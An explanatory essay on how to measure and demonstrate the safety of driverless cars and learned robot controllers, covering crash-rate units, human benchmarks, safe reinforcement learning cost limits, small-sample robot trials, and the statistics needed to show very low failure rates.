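The easiest mistake when comparing human and machine crash rates is to use different units. Waymo gives an example in which two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, or 0.5 per 100 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. If a driverless car travels 100 miles and hits somebody, its operator records one crash per 100 miles. Compared with the 0.5 figure, the car seems twice as dangerous as a person, though it crashed at the same rate as each human driver.

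In 2022, the United States had 5.93 million police-reported crashes involving 10.53 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A fleet's crash rate should be compared with the 3.3 figure. Comparing it with 1.9 makes the fleet look almost 1.8 times as bad relative to human drivers. This error is common because agencies usually publish the number of crashes. The 2024 rates, calculated here from NHTSA's crash and mileage totals and the vehicle counts in NSC's summary, are nearly the same.

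| Police-reported crashes, US, 2024 | Crashes per million miles | Crashed vehicles per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal | 0.011 | 0.017 |
| Injury, not fatal | 0.51 | 0.93 |
| Property damage only | 1.36 | 2.37 |
| All | 1.88 | 3.32 |

The familiar death rate can lead to the same error. It counts people killed, 1.19 per 100 million miles in 2024, while 1.69 vehicles were in fatal crashes over the same distance. A fleet with 1.5 fatal crashes per 100 million miles would seem worse than human drivers if compared with the death rate, but it is better when compared with the rate of vehicles in fatal crashes.

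Correcting for unreported crashes raises the national rate from 0.93 to about 1.4 vehicles in injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's benchmark for its own cities is 3.77. Most of the difference is presumably due to busy city streets, which have more crashes per mile than freeways and country roads, so a national benchmark would be much too strict for a robotaxi.

### Which human driver?

A well-matched benchmark still requires choosing which human drivers to compare the machine with. Waymo uses all the drivers in its areas, because it wants to know how its cars change the safety of current traffic. This is a sensible way to measure a benefit, and the data already exist. But it is a rather weak minimum standard, since the average includes people who are drunk, speeding or looking at their phones.

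According to NHTSA, 30% of US road deaths in 2024 were in crashes with an alcohol-impaired driver and 29% were in crashes that involved speeding. The two groups overlap to an unknown extent, so between 41% and 70% of deaths involved neither factor, or 0.49 to 0.83 deaths per 100 million miles. The true rate for sober drivers within the speed limit would be somewhat higher, because these figures still include the miles that drunk and speeding drivers covered, and nobody has counted those miles.

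For some tests, Waymo uses a stricter reference: an unimpaired driver whose eyes are on the conflict. No crash rate exists for this driver because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state. Engineers instead model how such a driver would respond in a particular emergency and check whether the automated car does at least as well. A car could pass this comparison and still crash often if it got into more emergencies than a person would.

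Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also sets a standard above the average driver. It requires the government to write safety principles under which automated vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and the roads will be safer than they would otherwise have been. The wording resembles the British test for careless driving, where a court asks whether someone drove worse than a competent and careful driver would have. This standard works well for judging a single manoeuvre, but it is much harder to turn into a crash rate because there are no separate accident statistics for careful and competent drivers, who also crash sometimes.

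Some engineers want machines to be much safer than human drivers. In 2017 Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driving-systems company Mobileye proposed a target of 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour of driving. They put the human rate at 10⁻⁶ and thought society would accept machines only if they were a thousand times safer. Assuming a speed of 25 mph, the US rate for 2025 is about 2.75 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, so their target would now require machines to be roughly 275 times safer than human drivers.

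Germany's ethics commission on automated driving took a more permissive view in the same year. It held that licensing these systems is justifiable only if they promise to do less harm than human drivers, which it called a positive balance of risks. This resembles the average-driver standard, except that it concerns total harm, which also depends on how much people travel. A service with an 80% lower crash rate reduces crashes as long as it drives fewer than five miles for every human-driven mile it replaces. If it mostly replaces train journeys, it may add crashes however well it drives. Waymo argues that total driving would have to rise by over 80% to cancel its benefit, but this is the wrong test because the effect depends on which trips its cars replace.

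### Is slightly better than average good enough?

*The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 report by Kalra and Groves of the American research institute RAND, makes the best-known argument for a low safety threshold. It models many possible futures and compares introducing automated cars when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Early introduction saved more lives in nearly all the futures over the short term and in all of them over the long term, and the difference could reach hundreds of thousands of lives.

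As a simplified example, suppose automated cars take over a fifth of US driving. At the 2025 rate, that share of driving causes about 7,300 deaths a year. Cars that are 10% safer would prevent about 730 of these deaths, and cars that are 90% safer would prevent about 6,600. If the safer cars are ten years away regardless of what anyone does, using the 10% safer cars in the meantime would save about 7,300 lives over the decade. Early use would save more if developers learn from the driving and improve the cars sooner.

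But early crashes might turn the public or regulators against the technology. In this example, a backlash that kept the better cars off the road for about 13 months would cancel the whole gain. Such a backlash is realistic. Teoh and colleagues point out that a single notorious crash was enough to end the programmes at Uber, whose test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and later at Cruise. But neither company had shown that its cars were safer than human drivers, so we can't infer from these cases how the public would react to a crash by a safer car.

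Total harm can also fall while risk shifts from one group to another. In 2024, US crashes killed 24,473 people inside cars, trucks and other enclosed vehicles, and 8,553 pedestrians, cyclists and others outside any vehicle. A technology that halved the first number and raised the second by half would prevent about 8,000 deaths a year, and would satisfy a rule that counts only total harm. But the additional deaths would be among people who had never chosen to ride in an automated car. Some passengers could also be worse off, because someone who always drives sober and attentively probably crashes much less often than average already, and a car 10% better than average could be more dangerous than their own driving.

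Machines may also crash in ways that people rarely do. In the Cruise case, another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of the automated car, which then dragged the victim along the road. An attentive person would probably have realised that somebody was under the car. In Jang's data, driverless vehicles also have a smaller share of single-vehicle crashes, and of crashes where one car turns across another's path, than human-driven ones. In same-direction sideswipes, the automated vehicle was stationary in 65% of cases, compared with 6% for human-driven vehicles.

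An unfamiliar kind of death is no worse for the victim than a familiar one, so unfamiliarity alone doesn't refute RAND's argument. It does make the prediction behind that argument less reliable, because experience with human drivers gives little warning of what will go wrong. Every car in the fleet also shares any flaw in the policy, although the company can correct them all with one update, which isn't possible with human drivers.

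### How safe do people want these cars to be?

Surveys suggest that most people want self-driving vehicles to be considerably safer than human drivers. In a 2019 study, Liu, Yang and Xu asked 499 people whether they would accept various frequencies of traffic deaths. Some respondents considered self-driving vehicles and others considered human-driven ones. Self-driving vehicles had to be four to five times as safe to be equally accepted. Half of the respondents hoped for a risk about a hundred times lower than the current one.

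Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan reported a similar reluctance in 2021, from three studies with 4,566 participants. They attribute it partly to a general distrust of algorithms and partly to people's belief that they drive better than average. That belief is common. In a 1981 study by Svenson, 88% of the American students who rated their own safety put themselves in the safer half of the group.

At most half of a group can be in its safer half, so many of Svenson's students were wrong. But most drivers can be safer than the mean. If 90 drivers each have one crash in some period and ten reckless ones have 11 each, the mean is two, and 90% of the drivers are better than that. A machine that matched the mean would crash twice as often as those 90. Some of the demand for a higher standard is reasonable, even if people overrate their own driving.

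The surveys are weaker evidence on exactly how much safer the cars should be. Respondents had to judge rates too low for anyone to grasp intuitively, and their answers may not predict what they would do. Passengers already ride with Waymo, even though the company hasn't yet driven enough miles to show how its rate of fatal crashes compares with that of human drivers.

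## What failure rates does reinforcement learning research report and accept?

Researchers who train controllers by reinforcement learning usually limit the average amount of unsafe behaviour per episode, rather than the probability of a catastrophe. Many of their tasks derive from OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of simulations in which, for example, a robot must reach a series of goals while staying out of hazardous areas. The robot earns a reward for progress and incurs a separate "cost" for unsafe behaviour.

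In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei keep reward and cost separate because, if the designer instead subtracts a penalty from the reward, nobody knows in advance which penalty will produce the desired level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the robot learns to behave unsafely, and if it is too large, the robot may learn nothing. A limit on cost lets the designer state the safety requirement directly.

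In Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, a robot typically incurs a cost of 1 for each collision or each time step above a speed limit, according to *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026). *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) set the cost limit at an average of 25 per episode, which is still common in 2026. A robot can therefore be unsafe for 2.5% of a typical 1,000-step episode and still meet the cost limit. If it makes a decision every 0.05 seconds, the limit allows 1,800 unsafe steps per hour.

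Because the limit applies to an average, very different policies can meet it. A policy that is unsafe for 25 steps in every episode has an average cost of 25, and so does one that is safe in 39 episodes out of 40 and unsafe for all 1,000 steps of the other. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) similarly criticizes average cost for not separating rare severe events from frequent mild ones.

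The limit of 25 is a setting the researcher chooses, which Ray and colleagues call a hyperparameter, and not a judgement about how much harm is tolerable. Researchers also commonly set looser limits for harder tasks so that the results are informative, whereas limits in aviation don't loosen when the design problem is difficult.

### What current methods achieve

*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) compared seven methods for safe learning on eight simulated tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. It counted a policy as safe if its average cost over 128 test episodes was below 25. PPO-Lagrangian, which raises the penalty for unsafe behaviour whenever cost exceeds the limit, was safe in 96% of the 24 cases, but earned the highest reward of any safe policy in only two. P3O earned the highest reward of any safe policy in eight cases, but exceeded the limit in 29% of all 24. Ordinary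 PPO, which ignores cost, was safe in 12%. It met the limit on two of the easiest tasks, so a policy can be safe on those tasks without a method designed for safety.

In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) argue that a limit above zero makes sense for costs like battery use or wear, but not when a violation would be catastrophic. They set the limit to zero and report the share of episodes without a violation. One minus this share estimates the probability that an episode contains a violation, which is the quantity δ would limit if every violation were a catastrophe.

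| Simulated task | Episodes with a violation | Average cost per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Car Circle | 1% | 0.28 |
| Point Push | 21% | 8 |
| Car Push | 29% | 14 |
| Point Goal | 32% | 18 |
| Car Goal | 34% | 18 |

All five policies come from the paper's own method, and all would pass the usual limit of 25 on average cost, including the two that violated a safety rule in about a third of their episodes. The average was even more misleading for PPO-Lagrangian on a task with a hopping robot, where 42% of episodes contained a violation although the average cost was 2.9, about a ninth of the limit.

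Some of the other methods tested were safer on the harder tasks, but mostly because the robot did little that was useful. On Point Goal, for example, C-TRPO avoided violations in 88% of episodes but earned a negative reward. No method avoided violations in more than 93% of episodes on any of the last four tasks in the table.

Easier tasks give much better results. On the hopping robot, Wagner and colleagues' method had a success rate that rounds to 100% and an average cost of 0.00028. At a cost of 1 per unsafe step, at most about one episode in 3,600 contained a violation. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) also reports violations close to zero after training, with a highest average cost of 0.03 over 1,500 test runs. If each violation adds 1 to the cost, as many as 45 of those runs could have contained one.

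Large reductions in violations often come with a large loss of reward. On the harder of two navigation tasks in *RECREG* (2026), a new method had a violation rate about 89% lower than a learner with no safety limit, but its reward was also 62% lower. Violation counts also depend on when an episode ends. One of the tasks in *CAPSULE* (2026) continues after the robot falls over, so a single fall can lead to many recorded violations.

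### Violations during training

A policy that meets the limit at the end of training may have broken it many times before then. Ray and colleagues therefore recommended reporting the average cost over all of training as well as the final policy's cost. This matters most for a robot that learns in the physical world, where early mistakes can injure people or break things.

Tomilin and colleagues tracked violations during training for four of their methods. On a task where a simulated humanoid must run without exceeding a speed limit, all four finished within the cost limit, but three had exceeded it earlier in training. P3O's excess over the limit of 25 per episode averaged more than 25 across all of training.

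Wagner and colleagues leave violations during training out of their safety goal because they assume that training happens in simulation or another setting where mistakes do no harm. That assumption is reasonable for a policy that stops learning before anyone uses it, but not for a robot that keeps learning at work.

### Robot trials counted in tens

Research on robot arms and hands more often reports a success rate, usually from few trials. Each rate in *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) comes from 10 trials, and even 10 successes out of 10 give a 95% confidence interval from 72% to 100%. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark, also uses 10 episodes per task, so a success rate near 50% is uncertain by about 30 percentage points either way. The paper recommends at least 100 episodes for conclusions about a single task.

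Small samples make it hard even to tell which of two policies is better. In *Physical AI*, a survey of learning robots, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) calculate that it takes about 356 trials of each policy to distinguish a 60% success rate from a 70% one. In an example from *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), two policies differ by 18 points after 20 trials each, but the apparently worse one still has more than a 10% chance of being better.

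The same survey finds gaps in the reporting of well-known benchmarks. RoboArena, which compares policies on real robots at seven institutions, does not report confidence intervals or the number of trials per policy. The Colosseum runs hundreds of test sets but trains each policy only once. The survey also points out that claims about unfamiliar objects depend on the number of objects tested. A hundred attempts to grasp the same five new mugs may produce a precise-looking percentage, but they are evidence about only those five mugs.

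A robot that never fails in testing may still have a substantial failure rate. From the number of trials alone, Gao and colleagues calculate a 95% upper bound on failure probability of 13.9% after 20 independent trials without a failure, and 5.8% after 50. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) gives a bound of about 1% for 300 runs without an incident, and notes that the bound would be weaker if the runs were not independent, for instance because many took place in the same session.

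Success rates also depend on what counts as a success. A robot that succeeds 90% of the time with retries may succeed much less often on its first attempt, and some of its successes may have involved human help. Short trials can also make a robot look more reliable than it would be on a long job. A separate survey, also titled *Physical AI* (2026), gives the example of a task with 50 independent steps. A robot that succeeds at each step 98% of the time would complete the whole task only about 36% of the time.

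### Longer runs and real use

Some learned controllers have run for much longer. Gao and colleagues describe a robot that made espresso for 13 hours and folded laundry in an unfamiliar home for more than two hours. But they note that a long run doesn't show how often the robot failed or needed help. To calculate a failure rate from the 13-hour run, a reader would need to know how many failures occurred and what counted as a failure.

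AutoEval, which tests robot policies automatically, comes closer to a usable rate. It uses learned programs to judge whether each attempt succeeded and to reset the objects afterwards. One installation ran about 850 episodes a day and needed human help three times in 24 hours, or about once every 280 episodes. This is a rate of interventions in a controlled test, not accidents, and three events are too few to estimate it precisely.

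Waymo, whose driving system includes learned components, publishes much stronger evidence from real use. Its rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles is about 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ per hour if the cars average 25 mph. That rate covers the whole service, including sensors, conventional software and human support, so it doesn't show how often a learned policy would fail on its own.

### The gap to engineering targets

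Suppose a robot completes 50 one-minute episodes without a failure. The 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is 5.8% per episode, or about 3.5 failures per hour. That bound is 3.5 billion times aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour.

| Evidence | Events per hour | Multiple of 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|
| No failures in 20 one-minute episodes (upper bound) | 8.3 | 8.3 billion |
| No failures in 50 one-minute episodes (upper bound) | 3.5 | 3.5 billion |
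| No failures in 300 one-minute episodes (upper bound) | 0.6 | 600 million |
| AutoEval, human interventions | 0.125 | 125 million |
| Waymo, injury crashes at 25 mph | 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 17,000 |

Most failed robot trials are events like a dropped cup, not a fatal crash, so the table doesn't show that the robot is 3.5 billion times as dangerous as an airplane. If only one failed trial in a thousand injured somebody, the bound on injuries would be a thousand times lower, though the gap would still be a factor of millions.

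The first three rows are also bounds rather than estimates. A robot with no failures in 50 trials might fail once in 20 attempts or once in a million, and 50 trials are too few to distinguish these rates. Much of the gap therefore comes from a lack of evidence, and nobody can tell from the trials how much comes from poor performance. The robot trials also include failures from any cause, whereas the 10⁻⁹ limit covers a single failure condition.

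### Are benchmarks supposed to measure safety?

These benchmarks can be defended as tools for comparing algorithms. OpenAI introduced Safety Gym partly to standardise comparisons, because researchers had been using different tasks and measures. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not transfer well to complex, safety-critical real-world uses.

A useful benchmark has to be hard enough for methods to fail. If every method failed once in a million episodes, a test of 128 episodes would almost certainly show no failures for any of them, and researchers couldn't rank them. A high violation rate therefore partly reflects the benchmark designers' choice of tasks, and doesn't show that they would accept the same rate in a product.

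This is a good defence of the benchmarks, but it doesn't show that the top-scoring methods will be safe enough to use. A method might score well by eliminating common collisions while leaving a rare and much worse failure untouched. Rare failures are also harder to learn from. Wagner and colleagues trained each policy for 20 million steps, or about 20,000 episodes of 1,000 steps. A failure that occurs once in a million episodes would have only a 2% chance of appearing in that time, so the learner would probably never get a signal to avoid it. Wagner and colleagues suspect that infrequent cost signals already contribute to the remaining violations on their harder tasks, where failures are far more common than this.

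Averages over a few training runs can also hide how much results vary between runs. Researchers usually repeat training with several random seeds, which are starting values for the random choices made during learning. Ji and colleagues used at least three seeds for some of their comparisons. Tomilin and colleagues found that three can be misleading, because on two tasks the first three runs happened to agree and gave a narrower confidence interval than 20 runs did. Even with 20 seeds, results on the hardest tasks remained uncertain by about 30%, because training occasionally failed to produce a useful policy.

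More seeds give a better estimate of how well a training method works on average. But a company would normally deploy one trained policy, perhaps in thousands of machines, and a safety claim has to be about that policy. Testing that claim would require running many more episodes with the same weights and counting how many contained a serious failure.

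## How many trials or miles does it take to show a low rate?

The simplest way to show that a policy rarely fails is to run it many times without a failure. To show that its failure probability is below p per episode, the tester needs enough independent clean episodes, n, to bring (1 − p)ⁿ down to α, the accepted error probability. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = α gives

n = ln(α) / ln(1 − p).

For small p, ln(1 − p) is nearly −p. Since ln(0.05) is about −3.0 and ln(0.01) is about −4.6, the tester needs roughly 3/p clean episodes for 95% confidence and 4.6/p for 99%. Statisticians call the 95% version the rule of three. It also means that after n clean episodes, the failure probability is below about 3/n at 95% confidence. The same multiples apply to an hourly rate.

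| Rate to show | Clean exposure, 95% confidence | Clean exposure, 99% confidence | Time for one machine at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² per episode | 299 episodes | 459 episodes | 2.5 hours |
| 10⁻³ per episode | 2,995 episodes | 4,603 episodes | 25 hours |
| 10⁻⁴ per episode | 29,956 episodes | 46,050 episodes | 10 days |
| 10⁻⁵ per hour | 300,000 hours | 460,000 hours | 34 years |
| 10⁻⁷ per hour | 30 million hours | 46 million hours | 3,420 years |
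| 10⁻⁹ per hour | 3 billion hours | 4.6 billion hours | 342,000 years |

The times assume 30-second episodes and a single machine that never stops, so running more machines would shorten them. To show that they meet the EU's criterion of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, 1,500 vehicles running ten hours a day would need to go about five and a half years without killing anyone.

A clean record is also hard to achieve, even for a policy whose true failure rate is below the target. If the true rate is half the target rate p, the policy has only a 22% chance of completing a test of length 3/p without a failure. The probability that a policy that meets the target will pass is called the test's power, and it rises to 74% if the true rate is a tenth of the target and 97% if it is a hundredth.

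### Allowing for failures

A test with failures can still support a low rate, but it has to be longer. If failures occur independently at a constant rate, and m is the expected number during the test, the number that actually occur follows a Poisson distribution. The probability of seeing k or fewer is

e⁻ᵐ (1 + m + m²/2! + … + mᵏ/k!).

The tester sets this equal to α, solves for m, and divides m by the target rate to get the required exposure. With no failures, the equation reduces to e⁻ᵐ = α, which is the rule of three. With one failure, it is e⁻ᵐ(1 + m) = α, which gives m = 4.74 at 95% confidence.

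| Failures seen | Exposure needed at 95%, divided by 1/p | Exposure needed at 99%, divided by 1/p |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 4.61 |
| 1 | 4.74 | 6.64 |
| 2 | 6.30 | 8.41 |
| 3 | 7.75 | 10.05 |
| 10 | 16.96 | 20.14 |

At 95% confidence, one failure raises the amount of testing required by 58%, and two failures more than double it. For a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour, the requirement is 3 billion hours with no failures, 4.7 billion with one, and 6.3 billion with two.

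Allowing one failure can still be sensible, even though it makes the test longer. A policy whose true failure rate is a tenth of the target passes the longer test 92% of the time, compared with 74% for the test that allows none. But the tester has to decide how many failures to allow beforehand, because extending a test only when it goes badly gives an unsafe system extra chances to pass.

### Driving to Safety

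The best-known use of this arithmetic is in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock. Its benchmark was the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would average three deaths in that distance, so Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far such a fleet would have to drive to measure its death rate. The random error in a count of x deaths is about 1.96√x at 95% confidence. An estimate accurate to within 20% therefore needs (1.96/0.2)², or about 96 deaths. At the human rate this takes 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the hundred cars.

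Suppose instead that the cars are 20% safer than people. After 5 billion miles, a test at 95% confidence would have only a 50% chance of detecting the improvement. Raising that chance to 80% takes 11 billion miles, or about 500 years. Showing a 20% reduction takes 161 million miles for injuries and 65 million for reported crashes, because these events are much more common.

Larger improvements are far easier to show. If H is the human rate and A is the fractional improvement, the formula in the RAND report amounts to

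n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × (1 − A) / (A² × H).

The two numbers in brackets come from the 95% confidence and the 80% power. A is squared because random variation in a death rate shrinks only with the square root of the miles driven, so detecting half the difference takes about four times the distance. The factor 1 − A appears because a safer fleet has fewer deaths, and so less random variation in their number. For a 5% improvement, the formula gives 215 billion miles.

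But the formula uses an approximation that Kalra and Paddock recommend only when more than 30 failures are expected. For an 80% improvement it gives about 180 million miles, which is too low, because even a record with no failures requires 275 million. The last two columns show the results of an exact Poisson calculation with the same confidence and power.

| True improvement over human drivers | Miles by the RAND formula | Miles by exact calculation | Most deaths the test allows |
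|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 215 billion | 222 billion | about 2,300 |
| 20% | 11 billion | 13 billion | 121 |
| 50% | 1.1 billion | 1.8 billion | 12 |
| 80% | 180 million | 580 million | 2 |
| 90% | 70 million | 440 million | 1 |

The correction matters most for very safe cars. It doesn't change the main conclusion that showing a fleet is safer than human drivers takes hundreds of millions of miles if the fleet is much safer, and many billions if it is slightly safer.

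### Is the RAND estimate too pessimistic?

Kalra and Paddock consider their figures optimistic because they treat the death rate for human driving as exactly known. That rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and comparing cars with an uncertain or changing benchmark takes more data. But they note that a regulator might need fewer miles if it only wanted to rule out cars that are noticeably worse than people. If the regulator would accept cars up to 20% worse, and the cars are really 20% better, the difference to detect doubles and the required distance falls to a quarter, about 2.8 billion miles.

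Critics have correctly pointed out that the benchmark counts deaths instead of crashes. Using the 2024 rate of 1.69 vehicles in fatal crashes per 100 million miles lowers the requirement modestly, to about 177 million miles without a fatal crash.

A more serious objection is that minor crashes are also evidence. They are far more common than fatal ones, and a car that rarely hits anything probably rarely kills anyone. This is a good reason to look at injuries and property damage first, and the RAND report includes figures for injuries and crashes too. But a low injury rate only makes a low death rate more likely. Demonstrating a low death rate this way requires knowing how often a crash is fatal, and the human ratio may not apply to automated cars because they have a different mix of crashes. If a fleet had 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but each was five times as likely to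 kill, its death rate would be no better than theirs.

The waiting times of centuries are also based on a fleet of only 100 cars. Ten thousand cars could cover 11 billion miles in about five years, but a fleet of that size would already be in service, and RAND was asking how to show that cars are safe before they are sold. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone can't show this, and recommended pilot schemes and rules that regulators revise as evidence comes in.

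Another complaint is that the calculation assumes a constant failure rate, but developers fix faults after a crash and can update every car. If each repair makes the system safer, perhaps the record of repairs could show a low rate sooner than a failure-free run could.

### Why finding and fixing faults doesn't shorten the test

In 1993, Butler and Finelli examined how long it would take to test flight software that is allowed one failure in 10¹⁰ hours on average. At that rate, a tester running one copy of the system would expect to wait 1.14 million years for the first failure, and a tester running 10,000 copies would expect to wait 114 years. Even then, a single failure would give a very uncertain estimate of the rate.

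Engineers had hoped to avoid this wait with reliability growth models. The tester runs a program until it fails, fixes the fault, and repeats. The tester then fits a curve to the times between failures to predict the failure rate of the latest version without having to test that version for as long.

In one experiment that Butler and Finelli used, a program's failure probability per input was 0.98 after the first repair and 0.0008 after the sixth. On the fitted curve, each repair cut the failure probability by about three quarters. If this trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 repairs. But the 23rd fault would cause a failure only about once in 10¹⁴ inputs. At ten inputs a second, finding it would take 340,000 years on average. Across the experiment's six programs, this average ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

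Faster testing helps only in special cases. If a program receives one input a minute and engineers can test it a thousand times faster than it normally runs, finding the last fault would still take between 19 and 66 years. Flight controls receive ten or more inputs a second, which leaves much less room to speed up testing, though simulation may help for other reasons.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, found the same diminishing returns in a military-style command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so testers fix them first. The remaining faults take longer to find, and fixing each one improves reliability less.

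These models usually assume that repairs work. A bad repair can add a fault worse than the old one, and the tester can rule this out only with another long run. The assumption is even less safe for a neural network, because retraining it to correct one mistake can change what it does in other situations.

### What a clean record predicts

A confidence bound on the failure rate doesn't directly give the chance that a system will survive its next flight or its next year. Littlewood and Strigini calculated this chance with Bayesian statistics, which treats the unknown rate itself as having a probability distribution. Suppose that before the test the observer regards all values of the rate λ as equally likely. After t₀ hours without a failure, the distribution of λ has density t₀ exp(−λt₀). At a known rate, the chance of surviving another t hours is exp(−λt). Averaging this over the distribution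 gives

R(t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, the result is one half. A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has a 50% chance of surviving another 1,000. It has a 91% chance of surviving another 100 hours and a 99% chance of surviving another ten.

A system must run for a billion hours without failure before it has even odds of lasting another billion. Higher confidence requires more failure-free hours for each hour of future operation. If 1,000 airplanes will each fly 60,000 hours, a 95% chance of no failure in the whole fleet requires 1.14 billion failure-free hours beforehand, which is 19 times the fleet's total.

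Someone with strong prior reasons to expect a low rate could claim one after a shorter test, but most of the confidence would come from those reasons. Littlewood and Strigini found that Bayesian and conventional calculations generally agree to within a factor of ten unless prior beliefs are extremely strong.

### What the arithmetic assumes

All of these figures assume that the trials are independent, that test conditions match real use, that the system stays the same, and that the tester notices every failure.

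Robot trials are often not independent. Suppose a laboratory runs 300 attempts in ten sessions, and the main risk is a badly calibrated camera that would spoil a whole session. The laboratory then has only ten independent trials, and ten clean sessions give an upper bound of 26% on the chance of a bad session. Treating all 300 attempts as independent would give a bound of 1%.

Conditions can also differ in ways that are easy to miss. Ladkin describes software that enters a maintenance mode when it receives a particular combination of inputs. Existing users' records don't contain that combination, but a new customer's data might occasionally include it, and the program would stop doing its job each time. In another case, developers assured assessors that a program didn't depend on GPS, but it soon stopped working properly after the assessors switched on a GPS jammer.

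A retrained policy is a new system, so the miles its predecessor drove without a failure count as evidence about the new policy only if there is some reason to think the two fail at similar rates.

Missed failures weaken the evidence more predictably. If the tester notices only half of them, a record with no observed failures has to be twice as long to support the same bound. But the fraction is usually unknown, and Ladkin points out that one failure can hide another.

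### What should happen after a failure?

Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, asked how much more testing a system should undergo after it fails a test and engineers find and fix the fault. The problem arose in the assessment of a nuclear reactor's protection system. The operator offered to run 5,000 simulated demands without a failure, slightly more than the 4,603 needed to show a failure probability below one in a thousand with 99% confidence.

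One proposal was to repeat the original test after a failure, giving no credit for the earlier successes. This ignores the failure itself, which is evidence that the failure rate is higher. It also gives an inadequate system repeated chances to pass by luck. If repairs made no difference, a system exactly at the limit would have a 1% chance of passing each time and a 63% chance of passing at least once in 100 attempts.

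Littlewood and Wright first considered a rule that keeps all the evidence. Their Bayesian version of the test requires 4,602 demands without a failure, or 6,635 in total if there is one failure. If the system fails on demand 1,000, it must pass another 5,635 without failing, which is harder than the original test. But if it fails on demand 4,602, it has to pass only 2,033 more.

They preferred to state the requirement as a prediction, such as a 99% chance of no failure in the next 46 demands. A clean run of 4,602 demands still meets it, but a single failure raises the total number of demands needed to 9,229. The clean run after the failure therefore has to be longer than the 4,602 demands originally required, however late the failure comes.

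Both rules assume that the repair leaves the failure probability unchanged, which is cautious if the repair worked but not if it introduced a new fault. The first rule also looks weaker by conventional statistical standards. A system exactly at the limit would pass without a failure 1% of the time and after a single failure another 0.6% of the time, so the chance of a false pass is already 1.6%. With unlimited extensions, it would eventually pass.

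### Tests that can stop at any time

Robotics researchers face the same problem when they compare two policies, look at the results, and then decide whether to run more trials. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) simulated this in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* using Barnard's test, a standard way to compare two success rates. Applying the test repeatedly as results came in raised the false positive rate above the intended 5%.

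Their own method, STEP, avoids this by fixing the maximum number of trials and spreading the 5% over all of them. In a towel-folding task, one policy succeeded in 56% of trials and the other in 92%. STEP could tell them apart after 19 to 23 trials of each, depending on the chosen maximum, which is fewer than the 50 the researchers had run. But it couldn't separate two policies with success rates of 68% and 76% after 100 trials of each.

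A newer method from Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, keeps a running score of the evidence that a new policy is better than an old one. The score starts at 1. After each pair of trials, the tester multiplies it by

1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀),

where r₁ and r₀ are the new and old policies' results on a scale from 0 to 1. The number ξ is like the size of a bet, and the tester chooses it using only earlier results. If the new policy is no better, the score doesn't grow on average, and its chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. The tester can therefore check after every trial and stop at 20 with an error probability of at most 5%. In simulated tasks that gave partial credit for unfinished work, this took about 70% fewer trials than a test of fixed size. The guarantee still requires independent trials under the same conditions.

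Two later papers extend this approach. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) ranks several policies while limiting the chance of any mistake in the ranking, with up to 50% fewer robot trials than earlier rigorous methods. *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (Chen and Weng, 2026) estimates one policy's average performance, using simulator results to reduce the number of real runs.

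Stopping early doesn't reduce the minimum number of trials needed to show that a failure is very rare. Suppose a rule based only on real trials accepts a policy after n clean ones. A policy with an unacceptable failure probability p produces that record with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the rule wrongly accepts it with at least that probability. Keeping this error probability at or below α takes at least ln(α)/ln(1 − p) trials, however often the tester looks at the results. Stopping early helps much more with bad systems. A fleet with ten times the human death rate would kill someone after about 9 million miles on average, so testers wouldn't need to wait for 275 million miles to see that something was wrong.

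## What have hundreds of millions of driverless miles shown?

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. That is almost the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated for a fleet with no deaths. About a third of the driving was in Phoenix, and the rest was in Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area.

Waymo publishes how many fewer crashes its cars had than human drivers would have had in the same places, both as a number and as a percentage. The counts in the table follow from these two figures. The intervals do not include uncertainty in the human benchmark.

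| Crashes to June 2026 | Expected at human rate | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
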